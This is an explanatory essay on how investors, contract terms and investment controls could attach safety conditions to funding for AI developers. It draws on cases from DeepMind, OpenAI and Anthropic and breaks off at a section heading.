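# Can investors and capital controls make AI developers safer?

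## How money reaches an AI developer, and where a condition can be attached

AI developers, the companies that train large general-purpose AI models, depend on outside money. Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, expected to keep about $117 billion from its stock market listing in November 2026 and a private share sale alongside it. Investors who supply sums of that size could attach a *safety condition*, which is any term of an investment that requires the developer to limit risks from its AI systems. For example, they could require an outside test before the developer releases a model, or a pause when a model shows dangerous abilities. Governments can also control this investment through laws on who may invest in whom, which they wrote for national security.

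How strict a safety condition can be depends on who decides at each step as money moves to the developer, which contract terms can contain a safety promise, and, most of all, how much the developer could raise elsewhere without making one.

### From a pension fund to a developer

Californian public employees pay pension contributions to CalPERS, the California Public Employees' Retirement System. It is the biggest public pension fund in the United States, with more than $500 billion, and its board and investment staff decide how much to put into each kind of asset. Venture capital, which buys stakes in young companies, received 12% of CalPERS's fund commitments in fiscal 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Calpers Boosts Venture, Growth Investments in PE Overhaul* (2026). S&P Global's *US, Europe pensions increase venture capital mandates* (2026) valued CalPERS's venture capital holdings at $8.73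 billion, still less than 2% of the fund. US pension funds together awarded $9.25 billion to venture capital in 2025, 39% more than in 2024.

If CalPERS commits the dollar to a venture fund, it becomes a *limited partner*, which supplies money to the fund but does not manage it. The *general partner* manages the fund, chooses its investments and casts its votes. The pension fund therefore picks a manager, often before anyone knows which companies the manager will invest in. When the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz raised $400 million from CalPERS for a new fund in 2023, Fortune (2023) could not establish what the fund would focus on. The North Carolina State Treasurer's *Select Investment Commitments Since Feb. 25, 2026 NCIA Meeting* lists a $370 million commitment to the start-up investor Y Combinator as an "early-stage venture capital commingled fund", which pools the state's money with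 that of other investors.

The general partner then finds a developer, negotiates the price and terms, and signs for the fund. A safety condition could be added to the contract at this point, but the pension fund, whose legal position keeps it out of management, takes no part in the negotiations. The developer's directors approve the sale of shares, and earlier investors may be able to veto it. The developer's executives then decide how to spend the dollar, which most likely leaves the company quickly. Zinner put Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure. The pensioner's dollar ends up with a chip maker or a cloud company, and several of those companies are Anthropic shareholders.

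A pension fund can shorten this chain by investing directly. Palazzolo reported in *Canadian Pension Fund PSP To Co-Lead Funding in Cohere* that PSP was to co-lead a round in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, at a $5 billion valuation. Lead investors normally negotiate the terms, so a fund in that position could ask for a safety condition itself. Endowments and foundations mostly invest through venture funds. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* mentions them as backers of such funds, at a time when at least four venture firms stood to make ten times their money on Anthropic. Few institutions will challenge a fund manager over a holding with that kind of return.

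### Five sources of money

Venture capital funds take minority stakes and protect themselves by contract, because they cannot outvote the founders. Private equity firms traditionally buy whole mature companies, often with borrowed money, and can replace the management if they dislike how the company is run. (Pension funds often count venture capital as a branch of private equity, as CalPERS does, so their statistics can combine the two.) Private equity firms do not get this control in large AI funding rounds. Anthropic's Series H round of May 2026 raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money, according to Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*. All the investors in the round together therefore bought about 6.7% of the company. GIC (2026) lists Blackstone, a private equity firm, alongside venture firms such as Lightspeed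 and General Catalyst, and names GIC itself among the co-leads.

GIC is a *sovereign wealth fund* owned by Singapore. Such a fund invests for a state, which may have aims besides profit and can wait longer for a return than a venture fund can. Investment by a foreign state also attracts attention from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investment in US businesses for security risks.

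Large technology companies invest in AI developers partly to win or keep them as customers. Their shares may carry little formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), for example, describes the holders of its non-voting Class N stock as "primarily strategic business partners". These investors' leverage comes from their supply contracts with the developer. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if rent goes unpaid, but says there is no evidence that a supplier has used those rights to apply pressure.

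A lender owns no share of the company, so all its power lies in the contract. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unusually clear example. Broadcom, a chip company, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent for computing equipment. Notes issued in normal conditions carry 9% interest a year, but those issued during what the contract defines as a "Breach Period" carry 13%. The higher rate applies without a lawsuit. A lender could tie the same increase to a missed safety test, though the Broadcom notes have no reported term of that kind.

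### The contract tools

Most American venture deals start from model contracts published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA). Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) calls them the industry benchmark. Lawyers split a deal's terms across several of these contracts, and which contract contains a term affects who can enforce it and how long it lasts.

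A *covenant* is a promise in a financing contract to do or not do something while the contract runs. The standard ones appear in NVCA's *[Amended and Restated] Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025). They cover insurance, employee agreements, bribery, cybersecurity and a list of policies that the company must put to its board, such as a code of conduct. The list doesn't include a policy on AI. An investor who has signed the agreement can enforce a covenant before an arbitrator or in court, whichever the parties chose, and can combine remedies. The model agreement sets no fixed penalty for a breach, so an investor who wants damages has to prove a loss.

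The bigger weakness is that covenants can be waived. The company can waive or rewrite a covenant for every investor if it treats them all alike and has the consent of holders of a set share, usually a majority, of the preferred stock (the class that venture investors buy). An investor with 2% can therefore lose a safety covenant at the next funding round without agreeing to the change. The one exception in the NVCA's draft is a provision that names a particular investor, which nobody can waive without that investor's written consent. Nearly all the covenants also end immediately before a stock market listing.

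A *protective provision* gives investors the right to veto specified decisions, such as a sale of the company. It belongs in the charter, which, as the law firm Gesmer Updegrove points out, is the only one of the model documents that a company files with a government agency. The preferred stockholders consent in writing, generally by the same majority that can waive a covenant. If the company acts without their consent, the act is void from the start, according to Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet*. That is a stronger remedy than damages, but it suits acts that exist only in law, such as a share issue. A court cannot undo the release of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The veto normally ends when the company goes public and preferred shares convert into ordinary ones.

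Investors can also obtain vetoes by separate agreement. Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate, amended its company law to allow such agreements after a court ruling cast doubt on them. Morgan Lewis (2024) noted that the company must receive something in return for binding itself.

A *representation and warranty* is a statement of fact that a company guarantees at signing, with liability if it is false. NVCA (2024) described these statements as the main subject of negotiation in the share purchase agreement. The buyer enforces them, and can usually either refuse to complete the purchase if one is untrue or waive the point and buy anyway. For statements that prove false later, Rutan (2026), in *Stock Purchase Agreement*, lists indemnification among the contract's terms. A developer could guarantee, for instance, that it has disclosed every serious safety incident to date. Listing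 on a stock exchange does not by itself end liability for a false statement, though contracts often limit the time for claims. The guarantee covers only the facts at signing, and the investor may be more worried about a model that the developer has not yet trained.

A *board seat* gives an investor's nominee a vote on the company's decisions. The investor cannot use the seat to enforce anything, because the nominee owes duties to the company and its stockholders, and the other directors can outvote the nominee. Some investors therefore ask for a list of decisions that need the approval of the directors they elected. The law firm Nixon Peabody gives large debts and a change in the principal business as typical entries, and the list could also include the release of a model. An *observer seat* is weaker because the observer attends meetings and reads the papers but has no vote. Under the NVCA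 model, the company may also exclude an observer to protect trade secrets, highly confidential information or its competitive position. A report on a model's dangerous capabilities might fit any of those exceptions. An investor whom the company wrongly excludes can go to court for access, but the observer right ends just before the company lists its shares, and board seats granted by contract usually end then too.

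An *information right* entitles an investor to regular reports. In the NVCA model these are financial: annual accounts within 180 days, quarterly accounts within 45 days, and the budget. Major investors may also inspect the books and question the officers, but the company need not create new information for them or show them anything it reasonably and in good faith considers a trade secret or confidential. They can sue for information the company owes them, unless holders of a majority of the major investors' shares have waived the right for all of them. Delaware law gives every stockholder a right to inspect records, but under the model investors give up that right until the company lists its shares. After the listing, the contractual rights lapse and securities law limits what the company may tell favoured investors.

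When *money is paid in stages*, the investor can enforce a condition without a lawsuit by withholding the next instalment. NVCA (2025) announced that its model documents now cover funding tied to dates or milestones. A commentary on Mondaq warned founders against vague milestones and against approval at the investor's discretion, and a vague safety milestone would cause disputes too. But the investor can also waive a milestone or pay early.

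When Anthropic listed its shares, it received $12.5 billion early from two investors. AMD, a chip maker, had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as AMD's chips reached delivery and deployment milestones, and Google could tie some of its funding to revenue targets. At the listing, AMD paid $2.5 billion and Google paid $10 billion. Zinner observes that Anthropic no longer had to meet the conditions for drawing that money. The milestones that Zinner and Rijo describe concern chips and revenue, not safety, although Anthropic blacked out large parts of the published contracts. Safety conditions would have lapsed for that money in the same way.

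Some of these tools can bring a foreign investment under CFIUS's jurisdiction. NVCA's drafters warn that an observer seat can do this, as can involvement, other than by voting shares, in decisions about the release of a "critical technology". If a model counted as such a technology, a sovereign wealth fund that asked for a say over its release could therefore turn a passive stake into one that CFIUS may review. Foreign funds that want to avoid a review have a reason not to ask for that say.

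### A sample safety covenant

A covenant that tried to avoid these weaknesses might read:

> The Company shall not release a Covered Model until an Approved Evaluator has run the tests in Schedule 1 and certified in writing to the Board and to [name of investor] that the model stayed below every limit in that Schedule. "Covered Model" means any model that the Company or an affiliate trains with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Company shall report any breach to [name of investor] within five days. During a breach, [name of investor] need not pay any outstanding instalment and may seek a court order halting the release. Only [name of investor] may waive this clause, and only in writing. The clause survives a public listing and binds any successor. After a listing, the Company shall publish each certificate on receipt.

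A developer might instead promise to "use commercially reasonable efforts to develop AI responsibly, in line with the Company's safety policy as amended from time to time". It could keep that promise by amending the policy the night before a release.

The NVCA model has precedents for both styles. On bribery, the company "shall not" make a corrupt payment, and it must stop and remedy any violation it knows of, answer investors' requests for certificates, and promptly tell major investors about enforcement action. On cybersecurity, it need only use "commercially reasonable efforts" over 180 days to do things that are themselves "commercially reasonable". An arbitrator can decide whether a bribe was paid more easily than whether an effort was reasonable, and the company will have records of its efforts to support its case. Courts can also interpret broad wording narrowly. According to the notes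 to NVCA's model charter, Delaware courts do this with general "no impairment" clauses, which forbid a company to circumvent investors' rights.

The court order and the withheld instalment matter more than they may seem to, because damages, the ordinary remedy for a broken promise, are close to worthless here. If the developer skips the test, releases the model and doubles its sales, the investor's shares go up and it has no loss to claim. Any harm from the model falls on people who never signed the contract. The investor therefore has to want to enforce the clause against its own financial interest, and has to act before the release.

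The sample has other gaps. It does not cover models that the developer uses only internally, and it depends on a list of approved evaluators that the company cannot change alone. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that funds, insurers, cloud providers and customers make outside supervision a condition of money, insurance and computing power. It suggests judging the supervisor's independence by who can fire it, which is a good test. The paper also acknowledges that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a laboratory facing an expensive stop can withdraw, restructure, or move the work to a jurisdiction that the contract does not reach. The words "affiliate" and "successor" in the sample prevent some of these escapes, but not all.

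### What a developer will agree to

A well-drafted condition has no effect if the developer refuses to sign. A developer compares each offer with its *best alternative offer*, the best funding it could get elsewhere without the condition. It accepts the condition only if the burden is smaller than the offer's advantage over that alternative.

The gap is smaller than the headline figures suggest. Suppose one investor offers $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $20 billion (the agreed worth of the company before the new cash) and asks for a safety condition. Another offers $1 billion at $19.5 billion and asks for nothing. The stake that the existing owners sell is

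stake = investment ÷ (pre-money valuation + investment)

which gives 1 ÷ 21, or 4.76%, for the offer with the condition, and 1 ÷ 20.5, or 4.88%, for the one without. The owners keep an extra 0.116% of a company worth about $20.5 billion to $21 billion. That is worth about $24 million to them. The valuations differ by $500 million, but the owners gain only on the slice they are selling. An outside test costing $5 million would pass. A delay that cost them $100 million would not, and they would take the lower valuation.

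An investor could persuade the existing owners to accept a condition by paying more for its shares. If the condition costs the owners $200 million, the investor would have to accept a 3.9% stake for its $1 billion, a pre-money valuation of about $24.6 billion. At the rival's price, that stake is worth only $800 million, and a general partner would find the difference hard to explain to its limited partners. Even if the investor gave the $1 billion away and took no shares, the owners would be only $1 billion better off than under the rival offer, so they would reject any condition that costs them more than that.

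The calculation assumes that a rival offer exists and that both sides can put a figure on the condition. For a possible pause in development, that figure is a guess. Without a rival offer, the gap becomes everything the developer would lose by going without the money, so an investor can demand a great deal. Some developers will accept a condition because they wanted the test anyway, so the investor changes little.

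In 2026 the market favoured the leading developers over their investors. *When Everyone Wants In*, an account of AI deals by the law firm Goodwin, cites $4.63 trillion of uninvested money in private funds worldwide. It reports that in the most contested deals, founders obtain vetoes over mergers, later financings and changes of direction, while investors accept narrower protective provisions than usual. Goodwin stresses that these deals are a small part of the market and that standard investor protections remain the norm elsewhere. But the companies whose models cause most concern are likely to be among those making such deals. A company with enough cash can refuse another billion dollars outright. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by its October filing and still had $131 billion on hand.

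Investors could change this calculation by acting together. If every large fund agreed to ask for the same test, as Rosenbacke and colleagues hope, no unconditional offer would remain to set the price. A single fund outside the agreement would bring the gap back if it had enough money.

### A condition on money is not a ban on money

When an investor sets a safety condition, the developer can get the money by meeting it, and the two can later agree to drop it. A ban blocks the transaction itself. A CFIUS review can end with the US president blocking a foreign purchase, and an *outbound investment control* forbids a country's own investors to fund certain foreign companies, or requires them to report it. The parties cannot waive either one. A developer also cannot lift an outbound ban by testing its models more carefully, because the ban depends on which country the company has ties to and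 what technology it works on. The developer may continue unchanged with money from other investors.

A ban affects the bargaining by removing offers. If the barred investor would have made the best alternative offer, the remaining investors can ask the developer for more, and they may well ask for a lower price.

Investors have already written one such ban into their contracts. NVCA's October 2025 agreement includes an optional covenant that the company will not knowingly become a "covered foreign person" without warning its major investors in advance where feasible. In the US outbound rules, that term means a company tied to a listed country and active in a listed technology. According to a footnote, the covenant is there because many investors could not put more money into a company that fell under the rules.

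## Investors who bought small stakes to promote safety: DeepMind, OpenAI and early Anthropic

When AI developers still raised millions of dollars rather than billions, a few wealthy people who feared the technology funded them in the hope of making them more careful. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, was one of them. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups, including several AI developers. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", meaning money from investors with no interest in safety.

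### Tallinn's 1% of DeepMind

DeepMind, a London AI developer founded in 2010, was an early test of this idea. Tallinn's fund invested in its second and third funding rounds and, by his account, ended up with about 1% of the company. He also sat on its board. A 1% holder cannot win a shareholder vote or block a waiver that needs a majority, so any influence Tallinn had probably came from his board seat and his relations with the founders. The stake lasted only until Google bought the company in January 2014.

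Tallinn used a different method at Faculty AI, a London company that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, reported that Tallinn's investment company held just under 9% of Faculty, but he paid for safety work there with gifts of ether worth about $434,000 in 2018 and bitcoin worth about $316,000 in 2020. Faculty's chief executive said the money had helped the company hire several safety experts. This result is easier to identify than any from the DeepMind stake, but such a gift only adds safety work and doesn't limit anything else the company does.

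### The terms of the DeepMind sale

DeepMind's founders obtained safety terms from Google when they sold the company. They could ask for a lot because they had a good alternative offer from Facebook. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google agreed to set up an ethics board. Google reportedly also promised not to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes or surveillance.

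*1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, reported further details in 2019. According to 9to5Google's summary, the two companies signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the purchase. The contract stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It also gave the ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks) that DeepMind might create. If that description is right, the founders had won far more than a typical covenant, because the agreement determined who would control what could become the company's most valuable asset.

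Outsiders could not check whether the board used any of this power. The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google about the board several times and received one answer on the record, from DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who said in January 2016 that the board had convened and was internal. DeepMind's leaders spent years unsuccessfully asking Google for more independence, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which drew on a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation. Their requests suggest that the 2014 agreement did not protect them well.

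The military promise is easier to trace. In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company chose not to renew the work (Fortune, 2026). Google then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that breaks international norms, but it dropped both pledges in February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

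In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". More than 580 employees had asked the company to refuse, The Next Web reported. According to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, the contract requires human oversight when the models are used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. The government can also request changes to the models' safety settings. Google has kept some limits, and in February 2026 it left a $100 million contest to build drone swarms after an internal ethics review. But it can change those limits at any time, which the terms of DeepMind's sale were supposed to prevent.

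The 2014 promise was hard to enforce from the start. Once Google owned all the shares, DeepMind's former investors no longer had a stake that would let them object. The founders might have been able to sue, but they now worked for Google. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. A promise about "DeepMind's technology" is hard to apply to Gemini, which the merged laboratory built.

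### Open Philanthropy's board seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, tried to gain influence without owning shares. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, in three annual payments of $10 million. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and that Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this larger grant.

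Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It thought that if AI transformed society within 20 years, OpenAI would fairly likely be an extraordinarily important organisation, with far more influence than groups that worked only on risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage careful study of future policy problems and alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. Open Philanthropy also hoped that its ties to a leading laboratory would give safety research more standing elsewhere.

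Open Philanthropy also disclosed some close personal ties. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These relationships would have helped Karnofsky learn what was happening inside OpenAI, but they also made it harder for outsiders to tell who was influencing whom.

Critics objected to the price almost at once. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, it must be getting something else from the deal, namely Open Philanthropy's public backing for its claim to be a safety project. But the money was not trivial to OpenAI, which spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter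 of its expenses. That implies total expenses of roughly $32 million, of which one annual payment from the grant would have covered almost a third.

The seat gave Karnofsky considerable influence at first, since he was one of four directors when OpenAI listed its board in early 2018. He left in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to start Anthropic. According to *Helen Toner on the OpenAI coup*, he invited Toner, a former colleague, to join the board that year. But Open Philanthropy's account of the grant mentions no right to name a successor, so the arrangement depended on whom the other directors would accept. Toner resigned in November 2023, after the board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and agreed to take him back. Toner (2023) wrote that the directors had acted to supervise the company effectively, not to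 slow its work.

It is difficult to say how much the seat changed before then. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". Moskovitz, writing on a public forum, did not name any. He said that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged the leadership to think about them. He also said that influence on a board is hard to prove and that he was unsure what could legally be shared. Some defenders of the grant pointed to OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment research, but Karnofsky had left the board two years earlier, and no public evidence connects the promise to his seat.

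### Anthropic's first large round

Tallinn also offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI. Kahn called him an early backer of the company, but Semafor reported that he put no money into it. When Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, partly because they thought OpenAI gave safety too little attention, Tallinn contacted them immediately. He led Anthropic's $124 million Series A round in 2021, in which Moskovitz also invested.

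A lead investor can often take a board seat, but Tallinn did not want one for himself. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at Open Philanthropy, because he wanted a director who would represent his worries. Muehlhauser joined the board and left in 2024. No veto or safety covenant from the round has become public, so Tallinn's only known influence was a say in the choice of one director, who owed his duties to the company and not to Tallinn. The next big investor from the same circle, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX run by Sam Bankman-Fried, got less influence when it later bought $500 million of non-voting Anthropic shares.

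By April 2023 Tallinn had concluded that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had published an open letter asking developers to pause new research for six months, and Anthropic and the other laboratories he had funded did not sign. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company had a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most careful developer, noting that it had held back its Claude chatbot while it addressed safety concerns. But he was no longer sure that anyone should be building such systems, and wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train them.

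He has since been less harsh about the investment itself. He has said that a world in which he declined to invest in Anthropic does not look obviously better to him.

### A voice inside, or a faster race?

People who defend this kind of funding believe that the developer will build its models with or without them, so someone who cares about safety may as well be involved. Moskovitz puts the probability that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%". He thinks it would most likely have run short of money sooner and done its 2019 fundraising and switch to a for-profit company earlier, or that its other donors would have given more. He hopes that the grant slowed things down.

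Critics answer that the grant could have mattered even if OpenAI would have survived without it. AI research is unpredictable, and each extra experiment is another chance of a result impressive enough to attract a much bigger investor. With $30 million less, OpenAI might have had less to show Microsoft before Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Moskovitz replies that OpenAI would have needed to raise only a modest amount to keep going, at whatever valuation it could get, and that its founding donors had already pledged up to $1 billion. His argument is probably the stronger one if only the money is considered.

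The critics' argument about recruitment is stronger. When a respected safety funder backs a company, engineers who worry about AI take it as a sign that they can work there in good conscience, and some of them will go on to make its models more powerful. Even some defenders of the OpenAI grant believe that safety-minded staff sped up AI progress by months or years, far more than the $30 million did, though they doubt that the grant was why most of those people worked there. Tallinn isn't sure, but he concedes that investors with a reputation for caring about safety may have helped Anthropic recruit at the start.

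Tallinn also had doubts at the time. He was glad to see a developer focused on safety but also thought of it as "proliferation", since another competitor could push the others to move faster. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he did not want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour. Tallinn has accepted this as a fair criticism when considering what would happen if everyone in his position followed the same policy.

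Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, rejects one premise of the proliferation worry. In a 2025 interview with Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, he denied that AI developers all wish they could slow down but feel forced to race. If most want to go fast, one more competitor changes their speed less than the critics fear. But a new rival can still draw in money and customers, and Karnofsky has a stake in the answer.

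Tallinn's other defence is that his policy is, roughly, to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that his donations will be most needed if AI advances very fast, which is also when his shares would be worth most. But shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Tallinn admits that the plan works badly if dangerous AI arrives before he can sell his. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 should ease that problem for anyone who still holds its early shares.

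### Does careful money replace careless money?

Tallinn's displacement claim can be put as simple arithmetic. Compare what the developer raises with the careful investor and what it would have raised without:

money displaced = careful investor's cheque − (total raised with it − total raised without it)

Suppose a developer wants to raise $100 million, other investors have offered $250 million, and a careful investor then puts in $40 million. If the developer still raises only $100 million, the careful investor's $40 million displaces the same amount from the others. If it raises $120 million because it likes the new investor, $20 million of the investment displaces other money and $20 million is extra. If the others had offered only $60 million, the full $40 million would be extra.

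An oversubscribed round is therefore the best case for the claim. But the investors who lose their place still have their money. A venture fund's general partner raised that money to invest it, and can put it into a rival developer or the same developer's next round. The careful investor may have changed who owns one company for a while without reducing the amount of money that careless investors put into the industry.

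A second problem, which matters more for safety conditions, is that a careful investor has little bargaining power in an oversubscribed round, because the developer has good alternative offers. The investor has far more power when nobody else would fill the round, but then its money makes possible work that would not otherwise have happened. So an investor can't easily claim both that its money didn't speed up development and that it bought a lot of influence.

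An investor can avoid this problem if the founders want that investor for reasons other than money. Tallinn believes Anthropic's founders did. He thinks they could have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps at a better valuation, but did not want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If he is right, his investment kept out other investors' votes and pressure as well as their money, and Muehlhauser may have taken a board seat that would otherwise have gone to a venture capitalist. But the founders chose that outcome, so it is weak evidence that an investor can make a reluctant developer safer. Critics also doubt that Anthropic could have started so easily without the backing of Tallinn, Moskovitz and the wider safety community.

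Any displacement in 2021 did not last. Anthropic had taken $300 million from Google by early 2023, and a partner at the venture firm Spark Capital joined its board after Spark made the largest investment in the Series C round. The entire Series A, including money from other investors, was less than 0.1% of the $141 billion that Anthropic had raised by October 2026.

### How later rounds shrink an early stake

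When a company sells new shares, everyone who does not buy some of them ends up with a smaller percentage. This is *dilution*. For each round,

stake after = stake before × (1 − share of the company sold in the round)

The table follows an imaginary investor who buys 5% of a developer in its first round, when the developer sells 20% of the company, and then buys nothing more. The last row uses the real size of Anthropic's Series H round in May 2026, and the other figures are invented.

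| Round | Share of company sold | Investor's stake afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 5.00% |
| Second | 20% | 4.00% |
| Third | 20% | 3.20% |
| Fourth | 15% | 2.72% |
| Fifth | 10% | 2.45% |
| Sixth | 6.7% | 2.28% |

Shares issued to employees would reduce the stake further. Founders' stakes are diluted too. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his holding in the carmaker Tesla had fallen from a majority to around 15%, PBS reported.

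An early investor can lose its contractual protection much sooner than the table suggests. After the first round, the first-round investors hold all the preferred stock. After the second, they hold 16% of the company and the second-round investors hold 20%, so the first-round investors' share of the preferred stock falls to 44%. If holders of a majority of the preferred stock can waive a safety covenant, the company and the second-round investors can then remove it without the first-round investors' consent. An early investor can prevent this with a clause that names it or a separate vote for first-round shares, but it has to negotiate that protection at the start.

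At the Series H valuation of $965 billion, the investor's remaining 2.28% would be worth about $22 billion. Someone with that much in one company has a strong financial reason not to press it for a long pause, even if they plan to give the money away.

An investor could keep the same percentage by buying more shares in each round, but few individuals could afford to. To stay at 2.45% in the Series H, the imaginary investor would have had to buy 2.45% of the new shares for about $1.6 billion. Kahn cites an estimate that Tallinn's fortune was $900 million in 2019.

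## OpenAI: the conditions its largest investors attached

OpenAI soon needed more money than donors would give it. In March 2019, two years after Open Philanthropy's grant, OpenAI announced a for-profit company, controlled by the original non-profit, that could take money from investors. Microsoft, SoftBank and Amazon have since attached conditions to tens of billions of dollars, and OpenAI changed its corporate structure partly to meet them. The published conditions concern access to technology, purchases of cloud computing and the kind of shares that investors hold. Two state attorneys general, rather than the investors, obtained the safety terms.

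### The capped-profit company

The new company capped the return for first-round investors at 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor, and according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits".

OpenAI also tried to limit the influence of investors' interests on its board. Only a minority of the non-profit's directors could hold a stake in the company at one time, and those who did could not vote when the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, for example over payouts.

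OpenAI also warned investors that its duty to its mission came before any obligation to make a profit, that it might never make one, and that they could lose everything they put in. It advised them to treat an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could know what role money would play once artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed.

These terms restricted only the investors. An investor who had accepted them would have had little reason to complain if OpenAI held back a profitable model for safety reasons, but the terms did not require OpenAI to do so. Below the cap, an investor still gained from faster sales, just as an ordinary shareholder would.

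### Microsoft's rights and the AGI clause

Microsoft became by far the largest investor in the capped-profit company. Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's investment since 2019 at more than $13 billion. In return, Microsoft received a licence to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, a share of OpenAI's revenue, and the business of supplying OpenAI with computing power.

The licence did not cover AGI, which OpenAI had publicly defined as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. OpenAI alone could decide when it had built such a system. If it declared AGI, Microsoft would keep its rights to earlier models but gain none to the new system.

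OpenAI wanted the AGI clause to stop any single company from owning a technology that it thought should benefit everyone. In practice, the clause gave OpenAI bargaining power. Microsoft had paid billions for access that OpenAI could restrict by declaring that it had reached AGI, and Fortune reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. The clause was not a safety condition, because OpenAI could have declared AGI, shut Microsoft out and released the model the next day without any tests.

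The two companies rewrote the clause in October 2025, as part of an OpenAI restructuring that required Microsoft's consent. Under the new agreement, an independent expert panel must verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first. PPC Land notes that the research methods exclude model weights and architecture, which Microsoft can use under other terms.

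Microsoft held 27% of the restructured company, a stake worth about $135 billion. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. The deal let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which may have added a competitor to the race.

The agreement requires Microsoft to use post-AGI models "with appropriate safety guardrails". It also allows OpenAI to release open-weight models, which anyone can download, if they meet "requisite capability criteria". The announcement defines neither phrase, and the guardrails condition restricts Microsoft rather than OpenAI.

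### November 2023: pressure without a vote

Microsoft had no seat on the non-profit's board and no vote on its members. When the board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, it told Microsoft only shortly before the public announcement. Three days later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them at Microsoft unless the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs.

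Venture investors also pressed for Altman's return. Within five days the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had fired him stepped down.

Microsoft could apply this pressure because it was able to rebuild much of OpenAI elsewhere. It owned the computers, had a licence to the technology, and could pay the staff. The board had the formal power to keep Altman out, but it might have been left running a company with hardly any employees. Those employees also had money at stake. The venture firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

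An investor could in principle use the same method to make a developer safer, by offering jobs to staff who refused to work on a reckless release. It would need the staff's support, as Microsoft did in 2023. The directors who lost that dispute were the people with a legal duty to put the mission first. Toner has denied that they were trying to slow the company's work, so investors did not overrule a decision to stop a dangerous model. But a later board that wanted to stop one would have to expect a similar reaction.

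Microsoft then took an observer seat on the board, which it gave up in July 2024. More importantly, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Altman's removal and return started the company's effort to restructure.

### Money that depended on a new structure

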